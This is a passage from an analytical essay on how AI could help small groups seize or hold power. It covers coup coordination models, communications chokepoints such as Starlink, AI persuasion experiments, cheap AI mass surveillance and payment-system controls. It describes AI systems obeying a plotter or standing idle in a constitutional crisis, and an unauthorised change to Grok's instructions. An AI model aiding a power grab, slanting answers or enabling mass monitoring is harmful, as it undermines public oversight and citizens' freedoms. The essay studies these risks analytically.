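A small example makes it possible to see what machines would change. Suppose joining a winning coup pays an officer 1, joining a losing one costs him 3, and staying out pays 0. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining is worth

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

In this example, an officer's expected payoff from joining the coup is above zero only if p, the chance he gives it of succeeding, is above 0.75. An officer who puts that chance at 70 percent therefore stays in his barracks, even if he would like the coup to succeed. In general, if he gains G when the coup succeeds and loses L when it fails, he joins only if p is above L/(G + L).

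Suppose an army has ten equal units and a coup needs six of them. The plotter commands one unit, so he has to win over five of the other nine commanders. If four of those nine units consist of machines that follow his orders, he starts with five units and needs one more. If five do, he has all six without winning over any other commander.

The machines also affect the commanders who remain. Suppose each commander thinks the others will each join independently with the same probability. The last column of the table shows how high that probability must be for him to reach the 0.75 threshold and join.

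| Machine units that obey the plotter | Commanders he still needs | How likely each must think the others are to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | about 56% |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | about 24% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | any probability, since his own unit is enough |
| 5 | none | does not matter |

With three machine units, the plotter has fewer people to convince, and each of them is easier to convince. Real commanders base their expectations on the same broadcast and the same rumours, so their confidence tends to rise or collapse together. This is why plotters and governments both fight for control of the broadcast.

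AI systems can help a plotter by doing nothing. Davidson points out that a plotter might need only 10 percent of the AI systems if the other 90 percent stayed inactive during a constitutional crisis. A designer might well consider inaction the cautious choice when two people both claim to be the lawful commander, but it would favour whoever moved first.

Machines could equally help the government. If five of the ten units were machines that always defended the elected government, no plot could gather the six units it needed, however confident the human commanders felt. Machines that follow orders regardless of the odds make the strength of whichever side commands them more certain.

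Fear of punishment also affects the officer's choice. Suppose the winners purge everyone who stayed out, so that staying out of a successful coup has a payoff of −1. The officer then joins if 4p − 3 is greater than −p, or when p is above 0.6. Capozza describes this effect in his own model, where undecided officers rush to choose a side because the losers face a purge. But he also finds that if the plotters seem vindictive enough, officers no longer want to put them in power.

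### The Medici and the shareholders

Outside a crisis, researchers have tried to find coordinated elites by mapping who has ties to whom. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici* (1993), the sociologists John Padgett and Christopher Ansell mapped marriages, business partnerships, loans and other ties among 92 leading families in fifteenth-century Florence, working largely from the historian Dale Kent's research. They then grouped together families with similar patterns of ties to everyone else, a method called *blockmodelling*.

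The Medici family was at the centre of its party. It married into old families from other parts of Florence and did business with newer families in its own neighbourhood, and these two groups had few ties with each other except through the Medici. The rival oligarchs had many ties among themselves and several competing leaders. They drove Cosimo de' Medici into exile in 1433, but they could not act together a year later, when a new city government was about to recall him. Rinaldo degli Albizzi called his allies to arms, but some hesitated, and Palla Strozzi, one of the city's richest men, backed out. Cosimo came home, and his family dominated Florence for the next sixty years.

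The coordination game suggests why the star did better. A Medici supporter needed to know only what the Medici would do, while each oligarch had to guess about many others. In *Social and Economic Networks* (2008), the economist Matthew Jackson used marriages among sixteen of the families to calculate that the Medici lay on over half of the shortest paths between pairs of other families, compared with about a tenth for the Strozzi. This evidence comes from one struggle in one city, however, and influence attracts marriages as well as resulting from them. Padgett and Ansell also doubted that Cosimo had planned the structure that benefited him.

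Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston mapped corporate ownership on a much larger scale in *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011). They started with 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database and traced their shareholders and subsidiaries, finding about 600,000 firms and owners joined by a million ownership ties. They then estimated how much business each owner could control, directly or through a chain of companies. A chain can let an owner control a company in which it has only a minority economic share. If company A owns 51 percent of B, and B owns 51 percent of C, then A can outvote everyone else in both, although its economic share of C is only about 26 percent.

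"The Network of Global Corporate Control", a 2011 study of 43,060 transnational corporations, found that 737 shareholders held 80 percent of the control over the value of these corporations. A core of 147 companies that owned large parts of one another held nearly 40 percent, and about three-quarters of the core were financial companies.

The researchers calculated who could outvote whom, but they did not observe any votes or meetings. Many readers nevertheless concluded that 147 companies run the world economy. Many of these companies were competing asset managers that held shares for their customers. When *New Scientist* reported the study in 2011, the economist John Driffill thought that 147 was too many to sustain collusion. The investment bank Lehman Brothers was among the fifty most powerful shareholders in the 2007 data. In September 2008 the New York Federal Reserve Bank called the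 heads of the biggest banks together for a weekend to try to save it, but Lehman went bankrupt on the Monday. Shared ownership may give companies common interests, for example in low taxes on dividends, but showing that they act together requires direct evidence of joint action.

### The Yemen chat of March 2025

The messages a small group uses to coordinate rarely become public while the events are recent. Some did in March 2025, because the US national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to a group chat on Signal, a free encrypted messaging app. The group was discussing air strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement that controlled much of Yemen and had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. Goldberg described the chat in *The Trump Administration Accidentally Texted Me Its War Plans*, and the magazine published most of the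 messages two days later.

The group's 18 listed members included Vice President JD Vance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the treasury secretary, the heads of the CIA and national intelligence, and several White House officials. President Trump was not in it, and neither was the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

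On 14 March they argued about timing. Vance thought striking then was a mistake, because European trade depended on the route much more than American trade did. He suggested waiting a month but said he would go along with the others. An intelligence aide wrote that nothing forced them to act at once. Hegseth replied that if they waited, the plan might leak or Israel might attack first. Then an account with the initials "S M", apparently the White House adviser Stephen Miller, wrote that, as he had heard it, the president had already approved the strikes. The argument ended after Hegseth agreed.

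The members of the chat decided little. They worked out how to explain the strikes in public and what to ask of Europe in return, and they dropped the idea of a delay. Trump had approved the operation elsewhere. Waltz mentioned a White House Situation Room meeting and a list of tasks that he had sent over classified systems. Military staff had chosen the targets, aircraft and timings. On 15 March Hegseth posted the schedule about half an hour before the first jets were due to take off, and the members later followed the results and congratulated one another.

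The members of the chat coordinated easily because they all served one president. A single report of what he wanted settled the matter, much as a word from the Medici could settle things for their supporters. The only technology they needed was a free app. AI could replace far more of the work done by planners and crews outside the chat than of the discussion in it. An AI agent managing such a group might also have noticed the wrong phone number, but it would have a complete record of the members' doubts, and whoever controlled the agent could read it.

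### Rivals at the top

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that a group's political effectiveness depends on both its potential for control and its potential for unity. A divided group with enormous resources may achieve less than a united one with few. Dahl thought that writers on ruling elites, including Mills, had not properly tested their claims. To show that an elite rules, he argued, they would have to identify its members, find important decisions on which those members wanted something different from other groups, and show that the elite regularly got its way.

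Dahl applied this approach to New Haven in *Who Governs?* (1961), studying party nominations, urban redevelopment and public schools. Different people led in each field, and hardly anyone apart from the mayor and a few other officials had much influence in more than one. He concluded that power in the city was dispersed among groups that checked one another, a view known as *pluralism*.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that studying decisions misses the issues that powerful people keep off the agenda. They had a point, since a company that nobody dares to regulate will not appear in a list of disputes over regulation. But their argument still requires evidence that an issue was kept off the agenda, and by whom. On the evidence above, Dahl's demand remains largely unmet for the global elite. The corporate study doesn't examine any decisions, and the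 Yemen chat shows a president's subordinates falling into line rather than independent power-holders agreeing on a plan.

AI could make such an agreement easier to reach by drafting terms that suit everyone and monitoring whether each member keeps to them. It might also create the shared expectation that Singh's plotters try to create through a radio station. If every commander privately asked the same AI model who would win and got the same answer, that answer could bring about the result it predicted. No one has tested this on people with real power at stake.

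The same technology gives allies new reasons to distrust one another, because the new ruler might replace them too after the plot succeeds. Suppose an officer foresees this and values victory at 0.2 instead of 1, while still valuing defeat at -3. By the formula above, he now joins only if the chance of success is above 3/3.2, or about 94 percent. A plotter with some machines needs fewer allies, but each one may be much harder to recruit. He could promise to keep them on, but it isn't clear what would hold him to that once they were no longer part of his forces.

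AI would probably help a group that already has an accepted leader more than a group of equals. A president can order his subordinates to adopt a system that follows his orders. Seven equals would first have to agree on whose orders the system follows. If they chose one member, the other six would depend on that person's goodwill. They could instead require several members to approve every order, but then any one of those members could block it.

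## Control of communications

A group that has settled who leads it still has to get its orders through and stop its opponents from organising. Plotters in past coups tried to do both by occupying a radio station. Communications today have three layers, and different people control each of them:

- Cables, satellites and mobile networks carry messages.
- Social media feeds and search engines select what people see, out of far more than anyone could read.
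- AI assistants compose messages on people's behalf and answer their questions.

| Layer | Who can decide | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying messages | Network owners, and the governments that license or pay them | Block or slow traffic, locate users, read whatever is unencrypted | Rival networks, contracts, courts, the cost of an outage |
| Selecting what people see | Owners and senior engineers of a few platforms, and governments that can order removals | Promote, bury or delete | Departing users, regulators, staff who talk to reporters |
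| Composing and answering | Companies that train AI models, and businesses that write the models' instructions | Choose what the AI argues for, leaves out or records | Rival models, outside testing, users' other sources |

### Starlink in Ukraine

Most networks have a few *chokepoints* that most traffic must pass through, and whoever controls one can watch or block that traffic. One of the most important for Ukraine's army belongs to a foreign company, Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose Starlink satellite internet service connects the army's drones, artillery and front-line units. In March 2025 Musk said that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", according to an AFP item that ran with Druker's *Senator questions canceling planned military satellites in favor of SpaceX* (2025).

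Musk may already have turned off part of Starlink by then. The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) carries a Reuters investigation into an outage around 30 September 2022, when Ukraine was retaking land near the southern city of Kherson. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage there and in parts of Donetsk province. The engineer told colleagues "We have to do this", and staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

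Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and long-range artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that the outage kept Ukrainian troops from surrounding a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and Kherson, so the outage probably delayed the advance rather than stopping it. Reuters could not establish how long the outage lasted or what prompted it. Its three sources believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a fear some senior US officials shared.

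SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Musk did not respond to Reuters. In March 2025, he had written about cutting Ukraine off, "We would never do such a thing."

People often confuse the Kherson outage with an episode in Crimea that same month. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there to prevent an attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol because SpaceX would have become "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Isaacson conceded that his version was flawed. Refusing to extend a service is less serious than cutting off troops who are using it, but in both accounts a businessman made a wartime decision that would normally belong to a government.

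The reported Kherson order took one owner, one senior engineer and some staff, and Reuters found no sign that any of them refused. AI could hardly have made the order easier to carry out. People who knew of it eventually talked to reporters, but the public learned of it almost three years later, too late to affect the battle.

Since then, contracts have given the US government more say in such decisions. Musk asked the Pentagon in October 2022 to pay for the service, and it signed a contract in 2023. Novinky's *Pentagon nakupuje služby Starlinku pro Ukrajinu* reports that the Pentagon kept the price and scope secret. In December 2024 Ukraine's army began moving its communications and drone control to Starshield, a military version that SpaceX runs over the same satellites. Digi24's *Kievul insistă pentru reînnoirea contractului pentru Starshield* (2026) says that Washington agreed because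 the move gave the Pentagon more control over how Ukraine used the system.

SpaceX changed its access rules again in February 2026, after Ukraine found Starlink parts in Russian drones. It introduced a list of approved terminals, and Ukrainian units had to register theirs through the army's battlefield software, DELTA. According to Eurocom's *Блокада на Starlink за Русия* (2026), an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry said the resulting loss of connection had made Russian ground attacks fail in some sectors. This is only Ukraine's account. The list gives SpaceX more precise control than the Kherson blackout did, because the company can disconnect one army while leaving the other online a few hundred metres away.

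In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian officials said that Starshield had stopped working on fast-moving drones. Service soon resumed, but only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour, too slow for many of the interceptors that Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones. At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop striking Russian refineries. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit the service had come from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). A senior US official said that the president had never made such a request, and Musk said that limits on Starshield were up to the US military or the president.

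The Wall Street Journal's sources disagreed, saying that Musk had personally ordered the limits, according to UNN's *Ukraine's contract for access to Starshield is nearing its end* (2026). 444's *Helyreállt az ukrán erők hozzáférése a Starlinkhez* (2026) adds that the newspaper also reported that Trump had called Musk to complain. Both sets of sources could be right if somebody in the White House asked for the limits and Musk ordered them. But if Trump had to call Musk, the contract had not given the government full control over access.

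Ukraine announced on 24 October that full speeds had returned. In November its second-ranking diplomat in Washington said that Kyiv still had no explanation, and that he wanted talks on renewing the contract, which ends in mid-2027. The Pentagon's inspector general had turned down senators' request for an investigation. At Kherson, four years earlier, only one person might have given such an order. With a written contract and a government customer, that number had grown to perhaps a dozen, but outsiders still couldn't find out which of them had given it.

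### Shutdowns by governments

Governments more often cut off their own populations, usually by ordering licensed operators to stop service. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, has counted internet shutdowns since 2016. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), its latest annual count, records at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 304 the year before. Myanmar had 95 and India 65. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, and protests accounted for 64.

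An increase of 3 percent could easily come from better detection. The total also counts a blackout in one township in Myanmar or a block on a single app the same as a national outage, so it doesn't measure how many people lost service. The number of times authorities or armed forces cut satellite internet, which rose from four to 14, is more informative because satellites were supposed to provide a way around national shutdowns.

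Shutdowns are hard to hide. A humanitarian worker in Myanmar told Radio Free Asia that people take cover as soon as the mobile signal drops, because an air strike usually follows. A shutdown can also give a whole population a shared grievance at once. Nepal suspended 26 social media and messaging platforms in September 2025 (UN Geneva, 2026). The ban helped set off mass protests that led the prime minister to resign within a week. But Uganda's government cut internet access during an election in early 2026, and the country's president went on to a seventh term.

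International law has done little to stop internet shutdowns. The UN Human Rights Council condemned the intentional disruption of internet access in 2016 (Internet Society, 2026), but the annual number of shutdowns has since reached a record. Cost is probably a stronger limit. 24tv's *Интернет под давлением* puts the economic damage from shutdowns in 2025 at about $19.7 billion and says that governments increasingly restrict particular platforms and services to avoid paralysing business. Software that could judge each message by its content would reduce the cost further, because governments could block calls to protest while shops and banks kept working.

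### Feeds and search

The owner of a platform can change what its users see without blocking anything. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer, citing unnamed employees, reported that Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, was unhappy because a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl had drawn more views than his own. About 80 Twitter engineers worked on the problem and multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000. Users noticed at once, and staff talked to reporters within days. AI coding agents could now do much of that work, which would leave far fewer employees who might tell reporters about it.

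During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to test whether feed ranking affects political opinion. For three months, they gave thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. The users saw quite different material and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. However, the experiment didn't test a feed designed to push users in one direction, and a company that secretly used one wouldn't publish the result.

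Whether people's opinions change may also be the wrong test. The group in the port scenario only has to keep people from seeing the harbour master's denial for an afternoon, and a person who never sees a post has no reason to look for it.

### The 2026 persuasion experiments

AI systems can also talk to people individually, and they do it well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting data.

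In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of persuader they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

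The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They voted on which proposals to argue and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, relative to the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
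| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, too little to distinguish from chance. Limiting the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed had a much larger effect, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

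The AI seems to have won because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across the groups the number of claims correlated closely with the change in opinion. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell the difference, and a higher share of false claims barely affected whether they thought their partner had made things up.

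In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. The researchers surveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A lasting shift of 1.9 points from a single short chat is still large by the standards of political advertising,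 and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would add to it or only renew it.

The experiments also don't show that AI can persuade a whole electorate. The participants were paid volunteers who sat through the conversation, and their persuaders were strangers. A friend or a doctor might do better than either the debaters or the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach often matters more than its persuasiveness. A change of opinion also doesn't reliably predict action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested 14,779 people and found that AI could raise the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated.

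If a campaign wanted a million conversations of 14 minutes each, human persuaders would need about 233,000 hours, or roughly 130 people working full time for a year. A rich campaign could hire that many people. Getting a million people to stay and talk would be much harder, and cheaper persuaders wouldn't solve that problem.

The companies that run AI assistants already reach hundreds of millions of people every week, so the experiments bear more on them than on campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides of a dispute can use the best AI, its developer can favour one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. They also note that cheap AI persuasion could have the opposite effect, by helping small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

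It may take very few people to change an AI assistant's answers. In May 2025 xAI's assistant Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the insertions were so crude. They would find it much harder to notice if an assistant only left out one side's best argument.

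### Monitoring without a large staff

A government used to need an enormous organisation to find out what its citizens were saying. In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and more than 170,000 informants for a population of some 16 million, but it could still listen to only a fraction of conversations.

Suppose a country of 50 million people sends 20 messages per person per day, or a billion in all. Even if each clerk read 5,000 messages a day, which would be fast, the government would need 200,000 clerks to read them all. AI providers charge by the *token*, a fragment of a word. If each message takes 300 tokens to process, including some context, and a cheap model costs ten cents per million tokens, then reading everything costs about $30,000 a day. The government would need a data centre or a contract with a cloud provider instead of the clerks.

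An AI model that reads messages will flag some by mistake. If it reads a billion messages a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will produce a million false alarms a day, and checking them by hand would require much of the staff it replaced. An AI agent could instead check each flagged message against the sender's other messages, contacts and movements. A government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people might skip this check, though people have less reason to obey when punishment is arbitrary.

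The same system could respond, for example by delaying a call to protest by six hours or by sending each person who seemed undecided a friendly message about the danger of going. Protesters, like officers in a coup, watch what others do before acting, so discouraging the first few hundred could matter more than persuading millions. There is no public evidence of a government doing this with individual conversations at such a scale.

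Existing systems are more limited. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examined six AI systems, including licence-plate cameras in the United States, live facial recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. It found features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies as well as autocracies, such as police access to centralised administrative data and human reviewers who don't follow oversight rules. The study relies on public records of systems that are often kept secret, and it doesn't measure how much labour the AI saved. It does suggest that human review offers little protection if the reviewer approves whatever the system produces.

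### Switching, competition and encryption

Competition should discourage companies from slanting their AI assistants' answers, at least for now. Users can switch assistants, and the four companies behind the models in the persuasion experiments compete for the same customers, so each has a reason to expose a rival that slants its answers. People can also switch social networks, but competition is a weaker check there because someone who leaves by themselves loses touch with everyone who stays. Competition offers no protection when a government gives every company the same order.

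People try to get around such orders with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another country. Downloads of one VPN rose by as much as 35,000 percent during restrictions in 2025, according to 24tv. Governments have responded by targeting users. After Jammu and Kashmir banned unauthorised VPNs for two months in December 2025, police penalised around 800 people and searched phones for the apps, according to The Indian Express' *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies* (2026). Russia and Iran are also developing systems that block everything except approved sites, which leaves VPNs much less to connect to.

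Ukraine has strong reasons to switch providers and has European support, but its army still couldn't replace Starshield during the ten days of restrictions. The European operator Eutelsat offered itself as an alternative in 2025, and Actualno's *Украинската армия още не усеща САЩ да са вдигнали ограниченията за Starlink* (2026) mentions plans for Nokia and the satellite company ICEYE to help Ukraine build its own system. Such competition may protect Ukraine in five years, but in an emergency an alternative helps only if troops at the front already have its terminals.

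Encryption is the best of the three protections against mass reading. With *end-to-end encryption*, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so a network operator can't read it even with unlimited AI. The operator can still see who contacts whom and when, which may be enough to find the organisers of a protest. It can also block the service. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, and Business Standard's *India records 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, among top globally* (2026) lists 27 blocks on it in 13 countries.

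AI assistants could weaken the protection that end-to-end encryption gives to messages. An assistant that summarises messages and drafts replies needs the decrypted text. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company may receive a readable copy of a conversation that network operators cannot decrypt. Running the model on the phone would avoid this, but the most capable models are too large for a phone. People who want the best help with their messages therefore have a reason to send them to one of a few companies.

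## Control of money

A payment instruction is a message, so whoever runs the network that carries it may be able to read or block it. In the port scenario, several employees could have delayed the payment to the port's creditor, but only up to a definite moment, which comes earlier than most people would guess.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the group's company keeps its dollars with a bank in Frankfurt and the creditor banks in New York. A payment of $300 million would go through five stages:

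1. *Instruction.* A treasury employee enters the amount and the creditor's account number in the bank's payment software.
2. *Authorisation.* A second employee approves the entry. The Frankfurt bank checks their credentials and the balance, and its software compares the names with sanctions lists. Compliance staff look at whatever the software flags.
3. *Message.* The Frankfurt bank sends an order to its *correspondent*, a New York bank where it holds a dollar account.
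4. *Settlement.* The correspondent pays the creditor's bank.
5. *Audit.* The company's accountants compare their records with the bank statement, usually the next morning. Auditors or investigators may look again months later.

The message in the third stage travels over SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative. SWIFT carries instructions but doesn't hold or move money. It reports that over 11,500 institutions were connected in 2024 and sent an average of 53.3 million messages a day over its main service, which covers securities trades as well as payments.

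The money moves in the fourth stage, over one of two American systems. In Fedwire, which the US central bank runs, a bank instructs its Reserve Bank to move money from its account there to another bank's account. Federal Reserve (2025) calls the payment "immediate, final, and irrevocable" and limits each one to a penny less than $10 billion. The average transfer in 2024 was $5.4 million but the median was about $18,000, so a small number of huge transfers make up most of the value. Federal Reserve Financial Services puts the daily total at more than $4.7 trillion.

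The other system, CHIPS, belongs to a company owned by large banks. It reduces the cash banks need by offsetting their payments. If one bank owes another $500 million and is owed $480 million, CHIPS can settle both debts with $20 million. The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* shows a daily average of 660,215 payments worth $2.21 trillion over the first 83 business days of 2026. The system has 42 participants, down from 52 in 2011.

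A person can stop the $300 million fairly easily until it settles, but after that the sender can only ask for it back. According to the Federal Reserve, the Reserve Banks can watch accounts in real time and cap how far a bank overdraws. These controls limit credit risk and don't check what the money is for. Staff at the receiving bank have the last chance to stop the payment, because they still have to credit the recipient's account. Swift found that on average 80 percent of a cross-border payment's journey time comes after the payment leaves Swift's network. That delay has occasionally saved a great deal of money, but customers dislike it, and banks and regulators are trying to shorten it.

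The hours when a payment system is closed also give people time to notice a mistake. The Federal Reserve plans to open Fedwire on Sundays and weekday holidays from 2028 or 2029. When it asked for comments on a longer, seven-day schedule, most of the small and midsize banks that replied opposed it, partly because of staffing. A bank that can't afford a weekend shift has a reason to let software approve payments instead.

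### Watching and exclusion

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), explains how networks like these give power to governments that didn't build them. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was developing its own system for messages between banks. European banks and other American banks feared depending on a competitor's system, so some of them created their own network, SWIFT. Each new member made SWIFT more useful to the others and leaving less attractive. By 1997 the banks depended on SWIFT, and the European Commission considered it a monopoly.

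Farrell and Newman call a government's use of such a network "weaponized interdependence", which takes two forms. In the *panopticon effect*, a government with access to a hub watches what passes through it. In the *chokepoint effect*, it restricts or penalises other people's use of the hub. To do either, a government needs physical or legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that are able and allowed to use that authority, and few governments have both.

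The United States has used SWIFT both to monitor payments and to cut off banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT records and searched them for terrorist financing, which newspapers revealed in 2006. In March 2012, SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks on the European Union's orders, while the US Congress was considering penalties against SWIFT itself. Foreign buyers of Iranian oil then had trouble paying for it. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Weaponized Interdependence*, Newman argued that this pressure ultimately led Iran to sign the 2015 nuclear agreement. It probably contributed, but Europe had also stopped buying Iranian oil, and Iranians had elected a president who wanted a deal.

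Later events make exclusion look less effective. President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions, including *secondary sanctions*, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with the target. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks again that November, although European governments still supported the agreement. *Introducing a New Paper on 'Weaponized Interdependence'* (2019) describes a proposal that Europe create financial channels outside American control. European governments did set one up, called INSTEX, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023. The United States could hurt Iran's economy over its allies' objections, but Iran enriched more uranium instead of meeting American demands.

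A few officials can already shut someone out of the banking system by adding a name to a sanctions list. Compliance departments at thousands of banks apply the list because the banks can't risk losing access to dollars. AI could replace many of those compliance workers, but that would remove little resistance because they seldom refuse now.

AI could make a bigger difference to financial surveillance, which used to require analysts who could follow money through many accounts. In July 2025, Fedwire adopted a new message format that carries more detail about each payment, which Federal Reserve Financial Services expects to help banks detect fraud. An AI system with access to the same details could also list everyone who paid the printing firm used by an opposition party. For now, the main obstacle is getting legal access to the data.

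### Bangladesh Bank, February 2016

Thieves have tested the human checks on payments. In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank used its SWIFT credentials to order 35 transfers from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The US government later attributed the theft to North Korea.

| Outcome | Orders | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped in New York | 30 | $850 million |
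| Stopped on the way to an account in Sri Lanka | 1 | $20 million |
| Paid into accounts in Manila | 4 | $81 million |
| Total requested | 35 | $951 million |

The credentials were valid, so the messages looked genuine to SWIFT. Stopping the payments depended in large part on luck. Reuters reported that year that the receiving bank's branch was on Jupiter Street in Manila, and that "Jupiter" also appeared on a US sanctions list in connection with Iranian shipping. The match prompted staff in New York to examine the orders more closely. The Sri Lankan payment failed because the thieves misspelled "foundation" in the recipient's name and a bank along the route asked about it.

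In Dhaka, the hackers had disabled the printer that recorded each transfer on paper, and staff assumed this was an ordinary fault. The theft began on a Thursday night, just before the Bangladeshi weekend. By the time staff understood what had happened, New York had closed for its own weekend, and Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. Bangladesh Bank's request to stop the money reached Manila before the branch had paid out most of it, but the branch paid it out anyway. A Philippine court later convicted the branch manager of money laundering. Much of the money went through casinos, and Bangladesh recovered only about $15 million in the first year.

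People and software together stopped over 90 percent of the sum, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the fraud. A system that compared each order with Bangladesh Bank's usual payments might have stopped all 35, because a central bank seldom sends tens of millions of dollars to private individuals.

### Arup, January 2024

Fraudsters used AI to steal HK$200 million (about $25 million) from Arup, a British engineering company, without breaking into a bank. A finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in London. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee suspected fraud until a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Every other participant was a *deepfake*, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The employee then made 15 transfers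 to five local accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, Bateman (2020) rated the financial threat from deepfakes as low at the time. He foresaw a criminal using a cloned voice to trick an assistant into sending a wire transfer. He thought each call would take careful planning and a criminal controlling it from a keyboard, but by 2024 criminals could imitate a whole meeting.

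The employee's first suspicion was correct. A call to the finance chief on a number the company already had would probably have ended the fraud, but a second approver who joined the same video meeting might have been fooled too. Impersonating someone on video wouldn't work against software that accepts only cryptographically signed orders. However, anyone who held the signing key could still give it orders, and in Dhaka the thieves had the equivalent of that key.

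Checks of this kind protect an account's owner from impostors. They offer much less protection when the order really comes from the people in charge, because then the only useful check is an employee who knows the order is genuine and still thinks it unlawful.

### Access to US Treasury payment systems, 2025

That situation arose at the US Treasury in January 2025. Its Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes nearly 90 percent of federal payments, worth more than $5 trillion a year. A government agency certifies that a payment is lawful, and the bureau then makes the payment.

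Days after President Trump took office, members of his team wanted to pause payments by USAID, the foreign aid agency. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, wrote that he didn't believe the department's payments bureau had legal authority to stop a payment that an agency had certified. He was on leave within days and then retired. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent approved access to the payment system for people working with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led.

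Two people received access first. Tom Krause, a software executive, had what the government called "over the shoulder" access, which let him watch bureau staff use the systems. Marko Elez, a 25-year-old engineer who had worked for Musk's companies, received a bureau laptop and copies of source code, and was supposed to be able to read data but not change it. Bureau officials later told a court that on 5 February they had mistakenly given him the ability to make changes in one payment system. They found no sign that he had used it. He resigned on 6 February over racist social media posts.

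In Farrell and Newman's terms, read-only access allows watching, while the power to make changes could also allow exclusion. A programmer who changes the rules in the source code could affect every payment of a given type, whereas a clerk who holds back a payment affects one recipient. Fewer people would have to know about the code change than if clerks held back the same payments individually.

Judges disagreed about whether to intervene:

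- In New York, where 19 states sued, a judge blocked DOGE access on 8 February. Judge Jeannette Vargas extended the ban on 21 February, holding that the states would probably succeed in showing that the Treasury had granted access in an arbitrary way. She made an exception for one employee in April and four more, including Krause, in May, after the government described their training and vetting.
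- In Washington, a judge refused a similar request in March because the plaintiffs had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm.
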